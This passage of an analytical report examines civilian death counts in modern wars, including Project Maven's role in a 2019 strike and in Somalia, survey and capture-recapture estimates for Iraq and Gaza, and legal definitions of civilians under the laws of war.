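The gap between official and outside figures was also wide in the American-led coalition's war on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The coalition has acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300, almost six times as many. Airwars says warring parties rarely track the effects of their own actions and do it poorly when they try.

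For *The Uncounted*, published in The New York Times in 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. This multiple is not comparable with Airwars' sixfold gap, because it concerns the share of strikes that killed any civilians, covers one part of Iraq, and predates the coalition's acceptance of more deaths after 2017. But Khan and Gopal visited sites without waiting for a claim, so they could find deaths the press had never reported. Their results suggest that Airwars' minimum is also too low.

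Outside information did not always change the official count. The coalition repeatedly asked Airwars for details of alleged incidents, but Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022) reports that this help often had no effect. However, OHCHR describes an incident in Iraq in which information from UN staff led to a coalition investigation, and the lessons shaped efforts to protect civilians in the battle for Mosul.

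### The Barisha strike

On an October night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that three men were driving home about 300 metres away. One of them, 35-year-old Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had just finished work as farm labourers at an olive press.

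Most American surveillance focused on the compound, and the human observers missed the vehicle. Computer-vision software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system described in the first section, detected it. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed Barakat's two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

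The software's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. According to the published account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is about the men inside, and detecting a vehicle does not show whether its passengers are fighters. Someone had to decide that they were a threat, on evidence the public has not seen.

The official record and an outside tally can therefore treat the same two deaths differently. The American count does not include them as civilian harm. Under its rules, Airwars could not grade them "confirmed" without an American admission, but it could still grade them "fair" if enough credible sources supported Barakat's account.

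### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, also looks at a whole campaign. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared its records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures in the first, second and fourth rows below, and the other rows are calculated from them.

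| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

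The rise in deaths per strike, from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), may be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that large would still appear about one time in four. The results also depend on what counts as a strike. In the war on Islamic State, the coalition's definition covered both a single bomb on a lone vehicle and dozens of bombs on a compound.

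Even if an increase were certain, it could not be attributed to AI, because the US government changed the rules for strikes in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, AFRICOM could then attack anyone it deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab. Previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. The government also lowered the required confidence that no civilians would be hurt from "near certainty" to "reasonable certainty", as Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

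The dates make it even harder to separate these causes. The "before" period includes more than eight months under the 2017 rules. The War Horse recounts that it also includes a loosening of the rules in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops. Data collection also changed, since the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

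Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but these figures could not have provided such evidence. The rise of a third in deaths per strike would be consistent with software that saved lives if the looser rules alone would have doubled the deaths, and with software that increased deaths if the rules had made little difference. Palantir, which became Maven's technology partner after Google left in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures do not support that claim either.

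Independent evidence raises some concern about the early software. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with other strikes on similar targets under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars and The Independent linked AI to one acknowledged civilian death, that of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in February 2024. They could do so only because an American official had said that the strikes in which he died used AI targeting.

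### When the official figures stop

Later comparisons for Somalia will be harder. By 3 April 2025, AFRICOM had reported about 76 combatants and no civilians killed in 14 strikes, according to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes*. Later that year it stopped giving casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, while the bombing intensified. It carried out a record 124 strikes in 2025, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), and at least 104 more by 1 December 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

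The official tolls were poor evidence that civilians had survived, but they gave monitors a claim to test against local reports and an approximate number of people killed in each strike. Without them, the public may learn only the date and rough location of a strike in a remote area held by al-Shabaab. If monitors record fewer civilian deaths per strike after 2025, the cause may be safer strikes or less information. Anyone who repeats the comparison with newer versions of Maven could mistake a loss of information for safer strikes.

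Journalists can document some of the civilian deaths that official counts leave out. The Guardian (2026) used photographs, video and X-rays to establish that an American strike on the town of Jamaame in late 2025 killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. The US has admitted none of these deaths. An investigation like this takes months, and nobody can do one for every strike.

Legal duties to report have produced more admissions. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) described a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that accepted that the two strikes had killed these civilians in Yemen in 2025. Airwars' grading system treats such an admission as enough to make a death "confirmed", even if there is no new information about what happened.

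## Household surveys and overlapping lists

A tally leaves out every death that nobody reported. Researchers can account for these deaths by asking a random sample of households who has died and scaling the answers up to the whole population. They can also compare several incomplete lists of victims and use the overlap to estimate how many victims are on none of them. Both methods often give totals far above the tallies, which has led to bitter disputes over the death tolls of the wars in Iraq and Gaza.

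### How a household survey works

In a war, interviewers can't travel to 2,000 households scattered at random across a country. They use cluster sampling instead: they pick, say, 200 places at random and interview ten households in each. This saves travel but costs precision, because neighbours share dangers. If a bomb killed someone in one flat, it may well have killed someone next door, so the second interview adds less than an interview in another town would. Statisticians call the loss the design effect:

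D = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of households per cluster, and ρ measures how alike neighbours are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, clusters of ten give D = 1.9, and 2,000 interviews provide as much information as about 1,050 independent ones. Clusters of 40 give D = 4.9, and the 2,000 interviews provide only as much information as about 410 independent ones.

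Samples rarely match the population, so researchers weight them. If half the country lives in cities but 60 per cent of the sample does, each city dweller gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each villager gets 50/40, or 1.25. The researchers then add up weights instead of people. This corrects each group's share of the sample, but it doesn't remove the bias if the city dwellers interviewed had lost more relatives than other city dwellers.

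A 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to the next. If researchers repeated a sound survey many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true value. The interval reflects only this sampling variation and does not account for errors caused by careless interviewers or by districts that nobody could enter.

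It also does not account for recall error. People forget deaths or misdate them, and misdating especially distorts estimates of excess deaths. If a family reports that a death from the month before an invasion happened the month after, the mistake lowers the peacetime baseline and raises the wartime rate.

Survivor bias, by contrast, makes household surveys undercount deaths. Suppose a war kills 100 people in a town. Fifty come from separate households that still have surviving members, and the other fifty come from ten families in which everyone died. Nobody is left to report the deaths in those ten families, so even a survey that reached every surviving household would find only half the deaths.

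### The dispute over Iraq

A team led from Johns Hopkins University surveyed Iraq twice with Iraqi doctors and published both results in the medical journal The Lancet. Interviewers for the September 2004 survey, by Les Roberts and colleagues, visited 33 clusters of 30 households. Two-thirds of the violent deaths they recorded came from a single cluster in Falluja, where there had been heavy fighting. Roberts and colleagues left that cluster out and estimated 98,000 excess deaths since the invasion of March 2003, with an interval from 8,000 to 194,000. Surveys that use a small number of large clusters tend to produce intervals this wide.

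Gilbert Burnham and colleagues ran the 2006 survey, which gave a far higher figure. In January 2008, Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization published the Iraq Family Health Survey, a much larger study of nearly the same period. The table compares both surveys with Iraq Body Count, the press-based tally described in the previous section.

| Source | Deaths covered, March 2003 to mid-2006 | Households interviewed | Total (95% interval) |
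|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham and colleagues | All excess deaths | 1,849 in 47 clusters | 655,000 (393,000–943,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | Violent deaths only | The same | 601,000 (426,000–794,000) |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | Violent deaths | 9,345 in 971 clusters | 151,000 (104,000–223,000) |
| Iraq Body Count | Reported violent deaths of civilians | None | About 48,000 |

The estimate of 655,000 Iraqi deaths, often compared with one of 151,000, includes non-violent deaths, which the smaller estimate leaves out. This difference in definition explains only about 54,000 of the gap. The other 450,000 comes from different estimates of how many Iraqis died violently, and the intervals around those estimates do not overlap.

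The Family Health Survey also covered deaths from all causes, and the overall death rate rose from 3.17 per 1,000 people per year before the war to 6.01 after it began. In a country of about 26 million, that would mean roughly 240,000 excess deaths in three and a quarter years, before correcting for deaths that families did not mention. This estimate narrows the gap only slightly, and it may overstate the excess because the pre-war rate is suspiciously low, which suggests that families had forgotten many of the earlier deaths.

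Iraq Body Count's researchers argued that the 2006 estimate had implausible implications. It implied that about 1,000 people a day had died violently in the first half of 2006, and that hospitals, ministries and news outlets had together noticed fewer than a tenth of these deaths. It also implied that around half a million death certificates were missing from official totals, since families had produced a certificate for 92 per cent of the deaths for which interviewers requested one. Burnham and colleagues answered that wartime tallies usually miss most deaths. Apart from Bosnia, they knew of no war in which such tallies had captured more than a fifth of the deaths that surveys found.

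Another objection was to how the interviewers chose households. According to the published account, they chose a main street at random, then a residential street crossing it, then a starting house and its neighbours. Neil Johnson, Michael Spagat and colleagues argued in 2008 that this method favoured homes near main streets, where car bombs and patrols were more common, and that the resulting "main street bias" could have roughly tripled the estimate.

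The size of any main-street bias depends on how much of the city the interviewers could reach. Suppose, for simplicity, that 4 per cent of people near main streets die violently and 1 per cent of everyone else. If interviewers can reach only the fifth of the city that lives near main streets, they will find a death rate of 4 per cent, two and a half times the true rate of 1.6 per cent. If they can reach nine-tenths of the city, the true rate is 3.7 per cent and their estimate is only 8 per cent too high. Burnham and colleagues replied that their journal article had shortened the description, and that interviewers had also included residential streets that crossed no main street. They did not release street-level records that would have let others check this.

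In February 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research, to which Burnham did not belong, censured him, finding that he had violated its code of ethics by repeatedly refusing to disclose essential facts about his methods. The association did not rule on whether the estimate was right. Later that month Johns Hopkins suspended his right to lead research on human subjects because interviewers had recorded names on forms, which violated the approved protocol. The university also compared more than 1,800 original forms with the data and found only minor copying errors, none of which affected the main results. That comparison answers the charge that data were altered in Baltimore, but it can't show how the interviews in Iraq were conducted.

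The British government publicly doubted the 2006 survey, although the chief scientific adviser at its own Ministry of Defence had privately called the design robust. The Family Health Survey had weaknesses too. Its teams could not visit about a tenth of their clusters, mostly in dangerous parts of Anbar and Baghdad. They used Iraq Body Count's figures to fill the gap. Some families may also have hesitated to tell government interviewers that a relative had died fighting.

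In 2013 Amy Hagopian and colleagues published a survey of 2,000 households that estimated about 405,000 excess deaths between 2003 and 2011, fewer in eight years than Burnham and colleagues had found in just over three. The interval ran from 48,000 to 751,000, and respondents had to remember events from long before, so the later survey cannot refute the earlier one on its own. But together with the Family Health Survey, it makes Burnham and colleagues' estimate of 655,000 look much too high. Iraq Body Count's total was almost certainly too low as a count of everyone who died violently.

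### The Gaza Mortality Survey

Spagat, one of the critics in the Iraq dispute, later led the first survey of the war in Gaza designed to represent the whole population, reported in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). A Palestinian research centre conducted the interviews between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Its teams could not enter North Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they sought out people who had fled from there to the two governorates (districts) that remained open. They worked in 200 sampling units: 70 ordinary census areas, 41 blocks in shelters such as schools, and 89 blocks of tents. Of the 2,058 households approached, 2,000 agreed to take part.

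Each respondent first listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and then said what had happened to each person. This order makes it harder to include a dead relative who lived elsewhere. The lists covered 9,729 people, 393 of whom had died violently.

The sample, including babies born during the war, represents about 2.18 million people, so each person in it stands for about 216 Gazans. The published code of the Gaza Mortality Survey shows that two of the babies also died violently, which brings the sample's violent deaths to 395 and the unweighted estimate to about 85,200. But the raw sample had too many men and too many small households. Spagat and colleagues corrected for this by raking, which means adjusting the weights repeatedly until the sample matches the population on several traits. In the code, Pedersen and Spagat (2025, *The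 Gaza Strip Mortality Survey*) match the sample to the population by age, sex, governorate and household size. The paper also lists type of dwelling, but the main calculation in the code leaves it out. Raking lowered the estimate to 75,200.

The standard error is 5,920, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 63,600 to 86,800 around the estimate of 75,200. If the researchers had picked the same number of people individually at random, the standard error would have been about 4,000. Clustering and weighting therefore more than halved the information in the sample.

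The health ministry in Gaza had recorded about 49,090 violent deaths by the same date, 34.7 per cent fewer than the survey's estimate. The survey also supports several larger totals:

| What the total includes | Sum | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths | – | 75,200 |
| Violent deaths and excess non-violent deaths | 75,200 + 8,540 | 83,740 |
| Violent deaths and all non-violent deaths, even those expected in peacetime | 75,200 + 16,300 | 91,500 |
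| Violent deaths, excess non-violent deaths and all missing people | 83,740 + 12,200 | 95,940 |

The last total is an upper extreme because it treats every missing person as dead, though some may be in detention or cut off from their families. Spagat and colleagues call this assumption implausible. Their main estimate treats all the missing as alive, so it must leave out the deaths of any who are still under rubble.

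The figure of 8,540 is based on only 64 non-violent deaths in the sample. Five were accidents. The code groups the other 59 as disease and similar causes, and 45 of those occurred without medical aid. Respondents were asked to call a death violent if someone was "killed in or because of fighting", so a patient who died because an attack closed a clinic would normally fall under disease. An organisation that counts deaths from deliberately denied treatment as direct would have to reclassify some of the 45, but the survey did not collect the information needed to decide which.

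Gaps in the survey probably make its estimate too low. Interviewers could not include families with no survivor aged 16 or over, and they missed about a fifth of the population, who had stayed in the closed areas. Spagat and colleagues calculate that the totals could rise by 7 to 27 per cent if death rates were higher in those areas.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2025) tested the ministry's list more directly, with a survey of its Palestinian staff that covered 2,523 people in their households. The list included 88 per cent of the deaths from injury for which families supplied an identity number. It included none of the non-violent deaths, which suggests that the ministry was not padding it with natural deaths. The gap of 12 per cent is much smaller than the 35 per cent, but families of medical staff probably know better than most how to register a death, and deaths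 without an identity number are the ones most likely to be missing from the list.

### Objections to the Gaza survey

In June 2026 The Lancet Global Health, which had published the survey, printed a critical letter by Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent data analyst. DellaPergola and Zlochin re-analysed the survey's public data and concluded that the sample did not represent Gaza, according to AlphaGalileo's summary, *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*.

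Their most striking evidence concerns Gaza9, one of the ten interview teams. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims*, the team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths while covering 8 per cent of the sample. Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that the households it recorded averaged about 3.7 people. The team must therefore have listed about 590 people, and roughly one in six of them had died violently. For the other teams combined, the figure is about one in 31.

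Spagat and colleagues had reported this anomaly. Without Gaza9, their estimate falls to 64,100, and the interval, 54,100 to 74,100, is still entirely above the ministry's count. They found that the team had worked in three sampling units in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties, and in five units in heavily attacked areas. A random sample can include such places by chance. They also found no discrepancies between the interviews that supervisors attended and those they did not.

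Zlochin objects that, in one place, Gaza9 found deaths in 10 of 20 households while another team a few buildings away found none, so he thinks the team, rather than the location, explains the pattern. His co-author, DellaPergola, seems less sure. Israel National News quotes him as saying that the two unusual teams appear to have sampled places where casualties were concentrated, which is close to the survey team's own explanation. A shelter that favours bereaved families could also differ sharply from the building next door, so comparing neighbouring sites does not establish whether the team or the location caused the difference.

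The size of the households is harder to explain. Gaza's households average 5.5 people, and about half the population are children. One interview team, Gaza9, recorded only 28 per cent children. A second, Gaza3, recorded an average of 2.8 people per household, 19 per cent children, and about twice the death rate of the rest of the sample. Deaths cannot explain the small households, because respondents were supposed to list everyone who had lived there before the war. Perhaps some respondents listed the dead but left out some of the living. That would inflate the death rate, and weighting cannot add the missing people. Spagat and colleagues are reassured by the small average across the whole sample, 4.9 people, because it suggests that respondents did not add relatives from other households. They may be right about the sample as a whole, but the data from these two teams may still be flawed.

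Removing both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, according to Zlochin, and brings the ministry's count within the margin of error. The best estimate would then be a little under 60,000, still about 10,000 above the ministry's figure. Dropping the teams that found the most deaths will lower any estimate, but the odd household sizes are a reason to doubt these teams regardless of how many deaths they found.

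The letter also draws on the interviewers' GPS traces. According to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, teams mainly visited homes along main roads at the edges of their areas, nearly skipped the side streets and sometimes surveyed the same area as another team. Spagat once made a similar complaint about Iraq, but the focus on main roads probably matters less in Gaza. Interviewers in Iraq usually found families on the street where they had lived through the war, whereas 130 of the 200 sampling units in Gaza were in shelters and tents. How close a displaced family's tent stood to a road in January 2025 is a poor guide to the danger the family had faced earlier. Replying to an earlier critique by DellaPergola, Spagat (2025) explained that interviewers in the camps numbered the tents from 1 to 100, drew a number between 1 and 10 and visited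 every tenth tent from there.

DellaPergola's earlier critique had also raised double counting. If a household of 12 lost one member and then split in two, both halves could report the same death. Spagat answered that Gaza has roughly 400,000 households, so the chance of both halves entering the sample is tiny. He is right, but a divided household also has two chances of selection instead of one, so it gets double weight in the survey. This doesn't distort the death toll if such households lost members at the same rate as others. But if a fifth of households split and lost 5 per cent of their members, while the rest lost 3 per cent, the true rate would be 3.4 per cent and the survey estimate would be about 3.7, making the death toll about 8 per cent too high. Researchers could correct for this by asking how many groups a household had split into.

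The critics also say the survey's number of prisoners is inconsistent with independent detention figures. Spagat had already responded to that point in 2025, saying that some families may believe a dead relative is in prison and others may have reported someone Israel had already released.

According to Zlochin's article, the survey's researchers responded to the 2026 letter by saying that the anomalies "were visible from early in the survey and actively discussed", and suggested that Gaza9's results may reflect a "genuine spatial concentration of violence". Zlochin replies that the paper describes no such discussion during fieldwork. The dispute weakens the precise figure of 75,200 more than the conclusion that the ministry undercounted, since even the estimate that excludes both teams is higher than the ministry's. The published interval is too narrow in any case, because it assumes that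 all the teams followed the plan.

### Estimating deaths that are on no list

Researchers who cannot send out interviewers can work from existing lists, using a method from biology called capture–recapture. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose a hospital lists n₁ of the N people killed in a city, and a charity independently lists n₂. The hospital has recorded n₁/N of all the dead. If the lists are independent, it should also have recorded the same share of the people on the charity's list. With m names on both lists:

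m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the hospital has 400 names, the charity has 300 and 120 are on both, the estimated death toll is 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000. The two lists together name 580 different people, so an estimated 420 are on neither. A smaller overlap implies more unrecorded deaths, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025) explains for general readers.

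The formula fails when the lists are not independent, which can happen even if nobody copies. If 500 of the 1,000 victims died in the centre and 500 in the outskirts, the hospital might record 70 per cent of the deaths in the centre and 10 per cent of those in the outskirts, a total of 400 names. The charity might record 50 per cent and 10 per cent, a total of 300 names. If the lists share 175 names from the centre and 5 from the outskirts, 180 in all, the formula gives only 667 deaths. Applying it to each area separately gives the correct figure of 500 deaths in each. Researchers can make this correction only if they know which trait made some deaths easier to record.

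Lists can also overlap too little. If families report to the charity mainly when the hospital has missed a death, the overlap might be 60 instead of 120, and the estimate would double to 2,000. Bad matching can also raise the estimate. If different spellings hide 20 of the 120 true matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used three lists: the health ministry's hospital records, the ministry's online survey of families, and obituaries on social media. The third list lets researchers check for dependence between the ministry's two lists, by testing whether they overlap more than chance would predict among people with an obituary. Researchers still have to assume how that pattern carries over to people without an obituary, including everyone on no list. Jamaluddine and colleagues averaged the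 results of several models with different assumptions about dependence. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury by 30 June 2024, with an interval from 55,298 to 78,525.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. According to NZ Herald, the statistician Patrick Ball, who co-wrote the evaluation of the Kosovo register described earlier, called the study strong but thought a range of 47,457 to 88,332 might have been a better headline than a single number. The newspaper describes this range as the span of all the models' estimates, while Spagat and colleagues treat it as the span of the models' confidence intervals. Either way, the lowest value is about a quarter higher than the 37,877 deaths the ministry had recorded by then.

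The ministry's count is 41 per cent below the estimate, so the estimate is 70 per cent above the ministry's count. The Lancet described the estimate as "41% higher" in a press release, carried by Scimex as *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, and news reports repeated the mistake.

Spagat and colleagues found an undercount of 35 per cent in their survey, close to the roughly 40 per cent estimated from the lists, and see this as rare confirmation of one method by another. The agreement is encouraging but rough. Between the two end dates, the estimated total rose by about 10,900 and the ministry's count by about 11,200. Taken literally, this would mean either that the ministry missed almost nobody in the second half of 2024 or that it was catching up on earlier deaths, but the intervals are far too wide to tell. The estimate from the lists also depends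 partly on the ministry, which produced two of the lists. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (2025) notes that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry.

### What surveys and tallies can tell an adviser

A survey can show an army roughly how many deaths a tally has missed, but the army still needs the tally to check forecasts for individual strikes. The Gaza survey had no question about where people had died, and its count of violent deaths includes people killed in ground fighting or by misfired rockets.

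One way to combine the two is to multiply the average recorded toll by 75,200/49,090, or 1.53. Suppose an army's software forecasts an average of ten deaths per strike and the records show 6.5. The multiplied figure is also about ten, so forecasts that seemed too pessimistic may be about right, and "correcting" the software downwards could make it less accurate. The multiplier is unsuitable for individual strikes, however, because tallies miss small incidents far more often than large ones, and a recorded toll of zero stays zero when multiplied.

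An adviser also needs to separate missed deaths from differences in definition. The largest total that the Gaza survey supports exceeds the ministry's count by 46,850. If the survey is right, 26,110 of these are violent deaths not on the ministry's list, and better recording could find many of them. The other 20,740 are excess non-violent deaths and missing people. Even with complete records, recorders would still have to decide whether to count a patient who died without treatment.

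## Who is a civilian and who may be attacked

Counting civilian deaths requires a definition of "civilian". For wars between states, treaties provide one that clearly classifies nearly everyone. No treaty defines the term for wars against armed groups, and the main interpretations of the law classify many of the people who work for these groups differently.

### The treaty definitions

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 deals with prisoners of war and does not define "civilian". Article 4 lists the people who become prisoners of war if the enemy captures them, including members of a state's armed forces. Members of militias and resistance movements that belong to a state also qualify if they have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carry arms openly and obey the laws of war. So do people who spontaneously take up arms as an invader approaches, known as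 a levée en masse. The list also includes some civilians, such as war correspondents and contractors who accompany an army with its permission.

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, contains the rules on targeting. Under Article 43, a state's armed forces are all the organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that state. Their members, except medical staff and chaplains, are combatants, and no court may punish them merely for fighting. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who is neither in the armed forces nor in a levée en masse. War correspondents and contractors therefore remain civilians, even though they become prisoners of war on capture. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts this last rule as customary law.

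Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who is not a member of the armed forces, so nobody falls between the two categories. A list of civilian occupations would always leave someone out, and an attacker could claim that those people were lawful targets. Under Article 50, the attacker instead needs grounds for placing a person in the armed forces.

"Civilian" is an awkward class for machine learning because it covers everyone who is not a combatant and has no features of its own. A system trained on labelled examples of both groups may learn what typical civilians look like. It could then give a night watchman with a rifle a high fighter score because he resembles few of the civilians in its training set.

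### The gap in wars against armed groups

The treaty rules for wars against armed groups use the words "civilian" and "armed group" without defining them. In 1975 a committee of negotiators agreed to define a civilian as anyone who belonged to neither the armed forces nor an organised armed group, as Melzer (2009) recounts in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The diplomatic conference later dropped this definition, along with most of the other rules on fighting in such wars, in a last-minute effort to simplify the text.

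Keeping the article would not have settled who belongs to an armed group. A state's law determines when a soldier joins and leaves its army, but armed groups have no equivalent. Some people join them by choice, others under threat, and others because their clan or family has joined.

Both simple answers have bad consequences. If everyone in an armed group is a civilian who sometimes fights, all of its fighters are civilians and regain protection from attack each time they go home. The enemy may lawfully attack even the clerks who issue the group's birth certificates if everyone connected to it counts as a member.

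### Civilian status and protection from attack

A person can be a civilian and still be lawfully attacked. Suppose a shopkeeper with no ties to any armed group fires at a passing patrol. The soldiers may shoot back, though he remains a civilian. On the usual reading of Article 51, he regains his protection from attack once he has gone home and put the gun away. The police may still arrest him, and a court may convict him, because he never had a combatant's right to fight.

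| | The enemy may attack | The enemy may not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a state's armed forces | A soldier, even one who is asleep or cooking | A medic, a chaplain, a soldier who has surrendered |
| Civilian | The shopkeeper while he fires at the patrol | The shopkeeper a week later |

The distinction between a person's status and what he is doing affects forecasts and casualty counts as well as targeting. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander leaves the shopkeeper out of the expected civilian harm while he is shooting but must include him a week later, when he has stopped. If the shopkeeper is killed while shooting, "civilian killed" is true of his status, though the soldiers had a lawful target. A database with a single column for "civilian or fighter" cannot record both facts. It needs one field for status and another for what the person was doing, with a time attached.

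### The Red Cross guidance of 2009

Melzer wrote his guidance for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, after five meetings of 40 to 50 experts each between 2003 and 2008. The guidance does not bind states or record a consensus. About a dozen experts eventually withdrew because they disagreed with the ICRC's positions, according to *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* in Just Security. Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote it, was one of them.

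Under the guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only through a specific act that passes three tests.

An act meets the **threshold of harm** if it is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. Tapping the enemy high command's telephones and clearing mines the enemy has laid both meet the threshold. Refusing to act as an informant does not, and neither does cutting off a town's electricity, unless the power cut has military effects.

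**Direct causation** requires that the act bring about the harm in one causal step, or form an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. In a drone strike, the person who marks the target and the radio operator who passes on the order both take a direct part, although neither fires the missile. How much the fighters need someone's help is irrelevant. Feeding them is indirect even though they cannot fight without food, but one of several lookouts at an ambush participates directly even if the ambush would have worked without him.

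The act must have a **belligerent link**, which means it must be meant to support one side by harming the other. Civilians who block a road to cover insurgents' retreat meet this test, but refugees who block a road and delay an army do not. The test concerns the purpose of the act, not anyone's private feelings, so a person forced to fight can still lose protection from attack, while a driver who doesn't know that his van contains a bomb keeps it.

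Preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it all count as part of the act. Loading bombs onto an aircraft counts even if the attack is a day away.

For armed groups, Melzer proposes a membership test called "continuous combat function". A person belongs to the group's armed wing, and ceases to be a civilian, if their lasting role is to prepare, carry out or command acts that pass the three tests. The enemy may then attack them at any time, including at home. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight counts as a member even before his first battle. Recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists, and people who smuggle or make weapons outside a specific operation remain civilians, however long they have worked for the group. Every Casualty Counts' *Combatant status* explains that casualty recorders can use the same concept to classify the dead.

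### The American membership test

The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) defines membership in an armed group much more broadly than the ICRC does. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* compares their provisions. Under the manual, someone may belong to a group if they do work that a state's army would call combat, combat support or combat service support, the last of which includes supply and transport. A rank or membership document can also indicate membership, as can following the group's orders, using safe houses closed to outsiders or travelling with members to remote places. Someone who never joined can count as "constructively" part of the group if they give its operations substantial support.

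The manual quotes a 2009 American court ruling that support staff are included because they are still in the enemy's command structure and may take up fighting at any time. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) defends the American approach and argues that the ICRC's test protects people who are effectively combatants.

Just Security's article accepts that support staff can be members of an armed group but finds the list of indicators too loose. Many of the indicators come from court cases about whether the United States could detain men at Guantánamo Bay, but a state may detain people it may not kill. One court considered a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence that a man was part of al-Qaeda. But where an armed group governs a whole district, ordinary residents may have no other guesthouse to use. The article also warns of a new inequality, because contractors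 who accompany a state's army remain civilians while people who do similar work for an armed group may not.

### The Israeli judgment of 2006

In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the government's policy of killing suspected militants in the occupied territories. The government wanted the court to recognise a category of "unlawful combatants", who would have neither a combatant's rights nor a civilian's protection. The court declined to do so under existing law. It applied the law of wars between states and held that members of Palestinian armed groups were civilians because those groups did not fight for any state.

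The court then read "direct part" broadly. People who plan an attack, decide on it or send others to carry it out take a direct part just as the attacker does. People who sell the attackers food or medicine, give general financial help or spread propaganda do not. The court also held that a civilian who fights once or sporadically regains protection after breaking away. If he has made an armed organisation his "home", the army may attack him even while he rests between attacks, because that rest is preparation for the next one.

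Under the judgment, the army must also have solid information about the person, arrest him instead if it can do so without too much risk, keep harm to bystanders proportionate, and investigate independently afterwards. The court said each case would depend on its facts, and it neither approved nor banned targeted killing as a whole.

The judges came close to the American view of how long a person remains a target, but they never called him a combatant. This matters when comparing Israeli and American figures for "civilians killed", because the Pentagon may count a man as a member of enemy forces when the court would call him a civilian.

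### Four critics and a reply

The *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* published four critiques of the guidance in 2010, along with an answer from Melzer.

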